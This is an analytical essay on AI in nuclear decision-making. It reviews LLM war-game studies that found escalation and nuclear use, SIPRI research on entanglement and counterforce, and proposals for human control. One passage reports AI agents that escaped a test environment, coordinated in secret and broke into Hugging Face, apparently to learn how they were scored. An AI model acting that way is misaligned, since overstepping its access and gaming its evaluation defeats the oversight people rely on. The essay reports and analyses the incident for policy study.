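The simulation Saltini cites is from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had one LLM play eight invented countries and told it in the prompts that its actions would have real-world consequences. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the results.

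The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. They also built up their armed forces, even in the neutral situation. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 per cent of the actions by GPT-4-Base, whose explanation for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The share was 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons.

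Rivera and colleagues scored each run by adding up points for its actions, with −2 for de-escalation and 60 for a nuclear action. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 and GPT-4-Base 19.1, although GPT-4-Base was far more likely to use nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions, which raised its total. A model that makes many small provocations can therefore score higher than one that launches nuclear weapons.

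SIPRI's June 2025 paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer misreports this experiment. It cites Rivera and colleagues for the claim that LLMs often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but the game had no human participants. Rivera and colleagues only remarked, citing other studies, that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. They also mentioned Emery (2021), who found that older computer models escalated more than human players.

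Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare LLMs with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say only that models can be more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options. Neither experiment therefore shows that LLMs are readier than people to use nuclear weapons.

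### Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games

Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in a two-player game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

Both players moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell it was accidental.

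At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the larger kind that could destroy a country. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear step into the most extreme one.

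Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games without a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of them and lost all four against the other models. When it played itself in one of these scenarios, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight.

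Payne suggests that safety training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate but did not prevent it from doing so under pressure. He acknowledges that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

The rules encouraged risk. The game had a winner, and a model about to lose on the last turn could lose nothing more by taking a risk, whereas a real leader who loses a province still has a country and a population to think about. Some prompts also told the models that an opportunity might not come again and described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk.

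### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, used short questions instead of a continuous game. Rivera and colleagues noted in 2024 that Scale AI had been developing LLM-based decision systems for the US military. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. For each nuclear scenario, a model had to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

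The researchers made different real states the decision-maker and, in some versions, told the models that the state's survival was at risk and raised a nuclear strike as an option. They asked every version five times, with the options in random order. Eight models gave 380,560 answers.

Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The added sentences significantly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three models, by up to 8 percentage points.

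The choice of state mattered more. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This may reflect the states' real policies. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An earlier test described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were most aggressive when playing the United States. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the tests measured different things, but they show how much a model's apparent tendencies depend on the test.

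The answers were also unstable. This table shows how often each model gave the same answer to an escalation question all five times, and how often its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options:

| Model | Same answer five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
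| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

An officer who asked DeepSeek once might receive a recommendation to use nuclear weapons that the model would not give if he asked again. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

A model's advice can also vary with language. Jensen and colleagues asked all their questions in English, but they cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Results from English prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would advise officers who work in Chinese or Russian.

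### What the simulations can and cannot show

Both recent studies tested GPT-5.2, but Payne found nuclear use in nearly every game and Jensen and colleagues found it in hardly any answers. Part of the difference comes from what they counted. Payne's 21 games lasted 329 turns, and both sides chose an action on each turn, so an average game contained about 31 decisions. If a player chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of decisions, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear use in a game would be

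1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

A rate that looks reassuring for a single answer would therefore lead to nuclear use in almost half of such games. Nuclear use in 95 per cent of games would take a rate of about 9 per cent, so the repeated decisions explain only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the rivalry, the deadlines and the need to win.

These simulations are useful for comparing models under identical conditions and for finding out what changes their behaviour. For example, GPT-5.2 seemed cautious in Payne's open-ended games but less so in games with deadlines.

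These simulations cannot predict how a military system would behave, because an armed force would add its own instructions, documents and training. They also leave out most of the people involved. Payne's models played national leaders, although he writes that nobody proposes to let LLMs make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues came closer to real use by asking for recommendations, but no leader read them. To measure the effect of such advice, researchers would have to give it to some groups of experienced officials and not to others, then compare the groups' decisions.

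The simulations also do not show why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that the models had learned from scholarly writing on international relations, which covers escalation more than de-escalation. Payne similarly points to cold war writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If they are right, developers might reduce the tendency by changing the training material.

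### Which objections survive better models

The strongest models of October 2026 are considerably more capable than those in any of these experiments. They probably invent fewer facts, but a model can solve very difficult problems and still make occasional mistakes on easy ones. In a warning system the occasional mistake may matter more than average ability. Suppose a model summarises 300 reports during one night of a crisis, and its errors are independent:

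| Accuracy per report | Chance of at least one error in the night |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 3% |

Most of these errors would be harmless, and human staff would make some too. But each tenfold cut in the error rate takes ten times as many tests to prove. Showing 99.99 per cent reliability would take about 30,000 tests, as in the earlier example of a weapon review, and the tests would have to resemble a nuclear crisis. Better models may reason well from the history of other crises, as a human adviser would, but nobody can check their advice against a real nuclear attack.

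Saltini expected models to become less transparent as they improved. More capable models may also worsen automation bias.

The evidence for misalignment is stronger now than when Saltini wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that can carry out tasks with software tools) left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

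This was real behaviour, while Saltini's example came from a game. The agents had gone far beyond their assignment to pursue something connected to it. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argues that the breach shows why governments can't rely on assurances about how a model will behave, and need several barriers between AI tools and any data or functions the tools aren't authorised to use. He writes that it does not show that an LLM could get into a nuclear command system.

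The incident is more relevant to an agent that searches intelligence databases or plans force movements than to a model that only summarises documents. The agent could do more damage because it has access to other systems. The model may still produce a wrong summary, but it has no tools to break into anything.

### The Firebreaks project

The ELN is working on the nuclear equivalent of a firebreak, a strip of cleared land that stops a fire from spreading. Its partners are the Arms Control Association, an American organisation, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The project, funded by Carnegie Corporation of New York, aims to produce a list of specific policies that would reduce the risks of AI in nuclear operations.

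The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* explains that the project responds to military leaders' calls for faster adoption of AI in nuclear forces and the systems around them, and to earlier recommendations that have been "tentative and scattershot". In 2024, the US Congress declared that AI must not compromise the principle that people act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The project's partners consider such a rule necessary but too abstract to prevent every kind of accident.

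Specialists in AI and nuclear operations will first draw up the policies, and the partners will test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States. The partners will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there. The ELN's main task is to find European contacts for this second phase.

Neither the ELN's description nor the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* notice lists any publications or results. The plan fills a gap in Saltini's brief, which calls for thresholds but does not set any. However, measures developed first for American conditions may suit a country with many sensors and a large staff better than they suit Pakistan or North Korea.

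One firebreak would be to keep a model that summarises intelligence disconnected from the network that carries alert orders, so that a person would have to act before one could affect the other. The people who set up OpenAI's test environment had also meant to keep the agents inside it, so armed forces would need to test such a barrier as thoroughly as the model.

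## SIPRI on AI outside nuclear systems as a route to nuclear use

A barrier between a language model and the launch network would not affect how armed forces use AI in a conventional war, where it helps them find targets, guide missiles and choose what to attack next. In *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI 2024), published in September 2024, Vladislav Chernavskikh examined what the newest kinds of AI could do for nuclear forces and what might hold them back. In June 2025 he and Jules Palayer turned from nuclear systems to conventional forces and asked how AI there could lead to nuclear use.

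Horowitz had already argued in the institute's 2019 volume that the greatest danger lay in conventional war. Funding helps to explain why the institute's emphasis later changed. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the 2024 paper, and Carnegie, which had made its second grant for work on this question, paid for the 2025 one. By October 2025, Su and colleagues were treating AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as a separate risk, alongside nuclear command and second-strike forces.

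### Clues from conventional forces

States publish almost nothing about AI in their nuclear forces, so Chernavskikh looked for clues in their wider defence plans. Many of the projects he found could help one country detect another's missiles, aircraft or submarines:

| Country | Project reported by 2024 |
|---|---|
| India | A planned fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites |
| United States | Labelled satellite images for training recognition software; underwater drones with software that detects threats |
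| Australia, Britain and the United States | Faster analysis of sonar data to track Chinese submarines, under their AUKUS defence agreement |
| France | Faster analysis of underwater sound |
| China | An underwater drone for hunting submarines |
| Russia | AI control for the S-500 air-defence system, which is meant to stop aircraft and missiles |

The American underwater software took only a year to develop because it used commercial technology. Private companies also do this kind of work. Rhombus Power, an American firm, claims to have alerted US government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches, but it did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

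Chernavskikh found many reasons why nuclear forces could be slow to adopt AI. Engineers would have to modify old military systems extensively to accommodate the new models. Few people are allowed to see classified nuclear data, which makes a model trained on it harder to check. Governments keep their nuclear red lines vague on purpose, which could cause errors in software that advises on an enemy's behaviour. Russia also relied on imported advanced chips, and its government scaled back its national AI plan after Western sanctions. Researchers at the Russian defence ministry described the opacity and fragility of current models as a major constraint on using AI in the missile forces.

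Most of these obstacles are smaller in conventional war. Armed forces have many pictures of ships and vehicles, can test recognition software every day, and lose less from an error than from a false warning of nuclear attack. They are therefore likely to adopt AI faster outside nuclear forces, which is a good reason to study its effects there.

### Shared satellites and shared launchers

Nuclear and conventional forces can share equipment, an overlap called entanglement, so an attack on one can damage the other even if the attacker did not intend it. Chernavskikh and Palayer give an American and a Russian example.

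Data from American early-warning satellites can also trigger American missile defences. An enemy planning to hit an American air base with conventional ballistic missiles would have a good military reason to blind the satellites first, because the defences would then have less time to react. But the United States would also lose its earliest warning of a nuclear attack, and its officers would have to work out whether that was the enemy's real aim.

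Russia's Iskander missiles can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, so an enemy that destroys a launcher to stop conventional attacks may also destroy a nuclear weapon. An enemy that sees an Iskander approaching cannot tell which warhead it carries. Pakistan reportedly had the same problem with the BrahMos in May 2025.

This overlap exists without AI, but AI could make attacks on shared systems more frequent. A program that searches drone footage could find Iskander launchers much faster than human analysts, but the footage would not show which warhead they carried. Commanders might then strike more launchers, and sooner, without knowing any better which ones were nuclear-armed. Chernavskikh and Palayer also stress what each side believes. If both think AI has made such attacks more effective, the attacker will be more tempted to strike and the defender more afraid.

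A state can reduce entanglement by building separate systems for nuclear and conventional forces, but this is expensive. It may also want to keep the overlap, since an enemy might hesitate to attack a satellite that serves nuclear forces.

### Software that advises commanders

Chernavskikh and Palayer identify two uses of conventional AI that could raise the risk of escalation. One is decision-support systems, whose functions they divide into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. An invented case shows the difference. During a conventional war, one side's drones film 12 enemy missile launchers leaving their base.

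| Function | What the commander sees | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A map with 12 launchers marked in red | The colour suggests a threat, and some sightings may be hours old |
| Predictive | An estimate that the enemy will fire within six hours | The software infers a plan from a movement |
| Prescriptive | A recommendation to strike the launchers now | The commander sees one option and little of the reasoning |

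A system that only describes a situation can still encourage escalation, because its layout and wording affect how people judge that situation. Software that converses fluently may also seem more capable than it is.

Automation bias makes such errors harder to catch. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect this bias to get worse as software becomes more opaque, because officers who cannot follow the software's reasoning have little basis for challenging it. Even officers who understand the software need time to check its results. Suppose a program produces 200 reports in a shift and an officer needs three minutes to check each one. If he has two hours, he can check 40 and must either trust or ignore the other 160.

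Chernavskikh pointed out in 2024 that officers who distrust AI may disregard correct surveillance data. Commanders therefore need to know when the software is reliable, and teaching them this is harder than telling them to be sceptical.

Horowitz warned in 2019 that speed adds to the problem. Sethi points out that keeping AI out of nuclear command does not solve it, because leaders deciding on nuclear use will still rely on data that AI has gathered and interpreted.

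### Missile paths and human intentions

AI predicts some things much better than others. Once a ballistic missile's engine has stopped, gravity and air resistance largely determine its path, so a computer with good radar data can calculate where it will land. Engineers can check the method against test flights.

No such check exists for an enemy's intentions. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish puzzles from mysteries, citing Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay. More data can solve a puzzle, such as how many launchers are at a base. A mystery depends on things that sensors do not record, such as how much a president is willing to lose. The president may not have decided yet, or may be bluffing.

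A government that planned to attack would move the 12 launchers out of their base, for example, but so would a government that feared an attack. If launchers left their bases in 95 per cent of crises that end in an attack and in 95 per cent of crises that do not, seeing them leave would not change the probability of an attack, however precisely the software tracked them.

People are often bad at judging intentions too. The useful comparison is between officers with the software and officers without it, but Chernavskikh and Palayer offer no evidence on this because the LLM war game they cite had no human players. They also write that AI, at least for now, cannot exercise doubt or recognise norms such as the taboo on nuclear use. That claim is too simple, since LLMs can produce sensible text about both. A better objection is that nobody knows whether a model's caution would last through a crisis.

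### Alert levels and the authority to launch

The damage that bad advice could do depends partly on how quickly a state can fire. Russia and the United States can launch some of their missiles within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy. China and India, which promise not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Crews would have to bring the two together before launching, which might give someone time to discover the error. This safeguard would weaken if China moved to launch on warning.

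However, if a state with a small force stores its warheads separately from its missiles, an attacker may be able to disarm it by destroying a few storage sites. A state that fears such an attack has a reason to put its warheads on its missiles early in a crisis, which would weaken the precaution against a hasty launch when tension is highest.

Chernavskikh and Palayer write that the leaders of France, Russia and the United States can each order a nuclear strike alone, while China may require a collective decision. They suggest that approval by several people at critical points would help catch technical faults and errors caused by bias.

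This would work best if the people had separate sources of information, because seven committee members who read the same AI summary could all make the same mistake. A committee also takes longer to decide, and a state that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may not accept the delay.

### Finding launchers and submarines

Chernavskikh and Palayer's other worry about conventional AI is its use for counterforce. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it and track it until a weapon arrives. Software can search satellite images for vehicles that analysts would miss and combine data from several sensors to follow one of them. It can also help pick out the faint sound of a submarine in large amounts of sonar data.

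Suppose a conventional missile has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher it is aimed at, but the attacker can track only half of the enemy's launchers. The chance of destroying any particular launcher is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so 11 launchers in a force of 20 would survive on average. If better software lets the attacker track every launcher, the chance rises to 0.9 and the average number of survivors falls to two, even if neither side builds a new missile.

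The size of the force then makes a large difference. If *n* is the number of launchers, *p* is the chance of destroying each one, and the outcomes are independent:

expected survivors = n × (1 − p)

chance that none survives = pⁿ

For 20 launchers and a *p* of 0.9, the chance that none survives is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. For 200 launchers, 20 would survive on average, and the chance of losing all 200 would be less than one in a billion.

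Better tracking cannot raise *p* above 0.9 in this example, because the missile fails one time in ten. If the attacker fired two missiles at each launcher, both would fail only one time in 100, so *p* would rise to 0.99.

| Launchers | Missiles fired | Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 40 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
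| 200 | 200 | 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 200 | 400 | 99% | 2 | 13% |

Few governments would gamble on even an 82 per cent chance, since a single surviving missile could destroy a city. But the defender cannot rely on the attacker's caution, especially if the attacker has missile defences that might stop one or two surviving missiles.

### Why independence is unrealistic

In practice, the launchers would tend to survive or be lost together. The same clouds could hide many of them from cameras, and one type of decoy could fool the software everywhere. An attacker who broke into the network that crews use to report their positions might find all the launchers.

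Suppose, as an extreme case, that the attacker's software works perfectly nine times in ten and fails completely the tenth time, while the missiles never miss. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still two for the small force and 20 for the large one. But for both forces, there is now a 90 per cent chance that no launcher survives and a 10 per cent chance that all of them do.

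Extra launchers of the same type add little protection against a shared weakness. Variety helps more, because an attacker needs different methods to find submarines, trucks and aircraft. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore see more danger for forces that are both small and less varied, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan.

Linked failures also make an attack riskier for the attacker, because the whole attack could fail at once. Nobody can rehearse against the enemy's real force in wartime conditions, so the attacker would not know beforehand whether the software would work. This uncertainty might deter a cautious government more than the average number of survivors would.

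### Large arsenals and Glaser's argument

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect important parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, and do not claim that AI will soon let anyone disarm a great power. They support this expectation with Charles Glaser's 2025 article *The end of MAD?*. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

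The calculation for 200 launchers supports the same conclusion. Even with very good software, an attacker would need a great many weapons to destroy silos, submarines and air bases at nearly the same time.

This argument is reassuring about Russia and the United States but much less so about smaller arsenals. It also leaves out Rickli's point that governments act on what they believe about a rival. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect advanced American conventional weapons to become more autonomous, and they think concern about these weapons is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up.

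Glaser's argument could ease such fears if governments believed it. But military planners usually prepare for bad outcomes, so a forecast that most of their weapons will probably survive may not persuade them to stop building.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

The war in Ukraine has tested what happens when conventional weapons damage nuclear forces. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that Russia uses to detect incoming ballistic missiles. The attack could have left a gap in Russia's warning system. Russian doctrine already allowed nuclear use in response to an attack on sites needed for nuclear retaliation, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

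Chernavskikh and Palayer link such attacks to the explicit mention of drones in Russia's revised doctrine of November 2024. The link is plausible for the Armavir attack. The best-known attacks on bomber bases came later, in March and June 2025, so they could not have caused the revision, though they may have confirmed Russia's concern.

Operation Spider Web, on 1 June 2025, was the largest of these attacks. Ukraine hid drones in lorries and launched them close to Russian air bases. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, writes that Ukraine used 117 drones, each reportedly costing at most a few thousand dollars, and caused an estimated $7 billion in damage. Ukraine seemed to be targeting the aircraft that launch cruise missiles at it, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. Wan takes that estimate from Pravda.ru, a Russian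 news site, whereas Ukraine claimed to have hit many more aircraft.

Some Russian experts suggested a possible nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but officials did neither. Ukraine reportedly had not told the United States about the operation in advance, but Russia could not be sure of this. That mattered because Russia's revised doctrine covers aggression by a non-nuclear state that has the support of a nuclear-armed one. The operation had therefore created a possible crisis between Russia and the United States, even though Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

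Wan describes the drones as trained through AI, but AI probably mattered less to the result than the lorries, which let the drones take off close to large aircraft parked in the open at known bases. Armavir was also a fixed target, so neither attack is much evidence of whether software can find a launcher hidden in a forest.

The attacks support SIPRI's argument about entanglement, but they are also evidence against the idea that any damage to a nuclear force leads quickly to nuclear use. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so losing a dozen bombers hardly affected its ability to retaliate. North Korea or Pakistan might react very differently to losing a dozen launchers. After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, SIPRI warned that strikes on nuclear-related military infrastructure, combined with disinformation, had risked a nuclear crisis (ThePrint, *Strikes on nuclear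 infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*).

Wan also warns that restraint so far may lead governments to assume they can control escalation and become bolder. Western support for Ukraine has partly been "learning by doing", in which each step showed how Russia would react. That method is riskier in space or cyber operations, where there are few precedents. If a satellite manoeuvres unannounced near another that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, the two governments may judge the danger quite differently, and ministries within one government may also disagree. A state could tolerate small cyberattacks individually but treat a series of them as a use of force.

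### The Stockholm workshop of September 2025

SIPRI discussed these problems with outside specialists in Stockholm on 22 and 23 September 2025. The participants were diplomats and experts on nuclear weapons, military AI and arms control, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Researchers from SIPRI's nuclear and AI programmes led the sessions, and Carnegie paid for the event. According to SIPRI, the group worked through three scenarios about how military AI might affect nuclear escalation so that the institute could develop specific measures to reduce the risk.

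Scenarios are a sensible method for this subject because they require people to specify what each side can see, how long it has and whom it can call. Participants from rival states may also interpret the same event differently, which a researcher working alone could easily miss. But SIPRI has not published the scenarios or named the seven states, and a discussion among invited experts cannot establish how likely any outcome is.

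SIPRI said the workshop would contribute to a forthcoming publication. No such publication appeared among the new titles in SIPRI's February or June 2026 newsletters. Wan's paper, published in January, covers similar topics, but the Global Challenges Foundation funded it and supported a separate series of dialogues.

The workshop returned to a question Chernavskikh and Palayer left open in June, whether military AI creates new escalation risks or makes existing ones worse. The cases they describe mostly suggest that it makes existing risks worse. Satellites, launchers and bombers served both nuclear and conventional forces long before machine learning, and Patriot crews trusted their computers too much in 2003. The strongest candidate for a new risk is software that interprets an enemy's intentions for a commander in fluent language, and no one has published a test of how officials in a nuclear-armed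 state would respond to it.

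## What human control means, and SIPRI's proposals of 2025

Governments have so far responded to the danger of AI in nuclear forces mainly by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear use. SIPRI published two studies in 2025 on what that promise means and what states could add to it. In March, Su and colleagues compared the few official statements on AI in nuclear weapons with broader efforts to govern military AI, looking for measures that states could also apply to nuclear weapons. In October, Su, Saalman and colleagues used official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing to compare the positions of the nuclear-armed states.

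### What the promise covers

In March, Su and colleagues explained that nuclear-armed states find this promise easy to accept because it makes a mistaken launch less likely without requiring them to change their arsenals, strategies or war plans.

Some of the pledges cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the wording that Britain, France and the United States adopted in 2022 covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision. In October Su and colleagues found that no state had fully explained which actions these are.

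Many steps could count as part of nuclear decision-making. In the United States, military commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the defence secretary approves the plans. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, but an executive council advises it, and a cabinet committee reviews the targeting strategy and the procedures for each stage of alert. Russia's doctrine requires someone to receive data on missile launches and to judge how serious a conventional threat is. Software could help with all of these steps.

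If governments promise human control over only the final decision, they can still use AI in every earlier step. Extending the promise to everything that informs the decision would, taken literally, cover the automated warning computers that states already use. Governments probably intend something in between, but they haven't said what.

### In the loop, on the loop, control and judgement

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only a person's place in a procedure. A human in the loop approves each action, while a human on the loop supervises and can stop it. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which Heller (2023) quotes, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without further input, even if a supervisor can override it.

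Human control depends on whether people have enough authority, information and time to determine the outcome. An officer who presses a button because an instruction appears on his screen is in the loop but has very little control. A ship's crew that switches on the Phalanx gun in an empty stretch of sea does not approve each shot, but it has considerable control over what the gun can hit.

American officials prefer the term "human judgement". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes it as an informed human decision before the use of force, for which someone is accountable. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023 and deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". He argues that the phrase suggests continuous supervision, which people do not exercise even over ordinary guided missiles.

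Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that a pilot fires where jamming has cut communications. A commander has authorised the attack, and the pilot has decided to launch. The missile then looks for its target with image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. He thinks this involves as much human judgement as firing today's radar-guided missiles. In a harder case, a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to find and attack enemy bombers and remains responsible for what it does.

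Horowitz is right that "in the loop" describes many existing weapons badly and can mean different things for a single shot and for a whole operation. But someone always sends the weapon, so a government could claim human judgement however much the machine decides afterwards. The term "human judgement" needs limits on how long the weapon operates and what it may attack, such as those SIPRI and the ICRC proposed in 2020.

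### Conventional and nuclear usage

Diplomats working on conventional autonomous weapons mainly discuss what happens after someone activates a weapon. According to a 2024 United Nations report, states think people should be able to understand the weapon and its surroundings, limit its targets, area and duration, change its mission and switch it off. Russia objects to the word "meaningful" and to any discussion of degrees of human involvement. Britain thinks the right amount of involvement depends on the weapon and the situation.

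The nuclear debate is mainly about what happens before launch, so limits on a weapon's area and duration matter less. The requirements for enough information and the ability to stop the process still apply.

The United States applies a stricter standard to nuclear weapons than to conventional ones. Its 2022 policy required a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, while it requires "appropriate" human judgement for conventional weapons. Horowitz accepts this exception because nuclear weapons are so destructive, although he finds the wording awkward. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", partly because the technology was immature. His view could therefore change as AI improves.

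Some equipment falls under both standards. If software chooses targets for a missile that can carry either kind of warhead, it is unclear which standard applies until someone decides which warhead to use. In its 2026 comparison of China, India and the United States, SIPRI looked for the points at which each might be applying human control or judgement. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department organisation, found that none of the three countries it discussed (China, Russia and the United States) had agreed on what meaningful human control means in operational terms.

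### Three hard cases

These invented cases show how the terms can give different answers:

| Case | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human judgement | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader approves a plan that AI drafted | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, if the leader understands the plan | Depends on the alternatives and evidence the leader sees |
| Officers relay an AI alert with two minutes left | Yes | Only in name | Doubtful | Very little |
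| A person launches a nuclear torpedo that steers itself | At launch | No, without a communications link | Yes, at launch | Over the choice of target, but not over the journey |

In the first case, software reads the intelligence, proposes nuclear strikes on six sites and drafts the order. The leader reads a summary and approves it. This keeps a promise that a human will make the final decision, but the software has chosen the sites and ruled out a smaller or non-nuclear response. Real control would require staff to prepare at least one alternative without the software, and the leader to see the evidence behind each option. No state is known to plan nuclear strikes this way. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), SIPRI's 2026 yearbook reports that AI in nuclear command is believed to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring.

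In the second case, a program reports incoming missiles and officers have two minutes to pass the alert to their leader. They can check it against a radar, a satellite and another command post, but each check takes 90 seconds and they must do them in turn, so they have time for only one. The officers are in the loop but have little basis for disagreeing with the machine. Adding more officers would help only if they could carry out the checks at the same time. A state whose forces would survive an attack has the better option of waiting.

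According to *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, there is less time to check a warning and make a decision than at any point since the cold war, partly because of Russian hypersonic weapons. This claim is more plausible for missiles launched from nearby than for those fired between continents.

The torpedo, which resembles Russia's Poseidon, is the hardest case to classify. If a person chooses the target and the machine only navigates to it, the torpedo probably meets Horowitz's standard of judgement. It may not even be an autonomous weapon, because the definition that *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes as predominant requires such a weapon to select its own targets. But the torpedo could take days to arrive, and the war might end first. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but its flight lasts minutes. A useful rule for such torpedoes would therefore have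 to cover the ability to cancel an attack as well as the decision to launch it.

### SIPRI's proposals

In March, Su and colleagues proposed a two-tier approach, similar to one that some states favour for conventional autonomous weapons. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then agree on specific limits for particular systems and update those limits as technology changes.

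Su and colleagues wanted the limits to apply to nuclear functions, not to types of AI. Technical definitions go out of date quickly, and armed forces can adapt civilian models. In 2024, for example, the Chinese military built an intelligence analysis tool from a publicly available Meta model. A rule about missile warning would still apply if engineers replaced the AI model in the warning system.

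The October report contains most of the specific proposals. The obstacles in this table include some that Su and colleagues name and others that follow from the proposals themselves:

| Proposal | Who would act | Forum | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared lists of destabilising AI uses | Nuclear-armed states | Bilateral or multilateral talks | States want some of the uses that their rivals fear |
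| Testing standards | National regulators and allied governments | National procedures and alliances such as AUKUS | Secrecy, and NPT limits on sharing nuclear information |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems | Nuclear-armed states | An international agreement | Definition and verification |
| Rules of behaviour | Rival armed forces | Bilateral or regional agreements | Outsiders cannot see what software is doing |
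| AI hotlines | Pairs of rivals | Bilateral agreements | Officials must trust the link and admit faults |
| National declarations | Each nuclear-armed state | National statements, perhaps with Security Council endorsement | Nobody can check them |
| UN study | UN member states | The Conference on Disarmament or the General Assembly's First Committee | Disputes over disarmament |

### Lists, tests and a ban

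To draw up a shared list, states would identify the features of AI that they consider destabilising, work out how each might affect nuclear command, and discuss remedies. They could probably agree quickly to rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons without human approval, because few governments want one. Agreeing on software that tracks submarines would be much harder, because one side might consider it essential for defence while the other sees it as a threat to its second strike.

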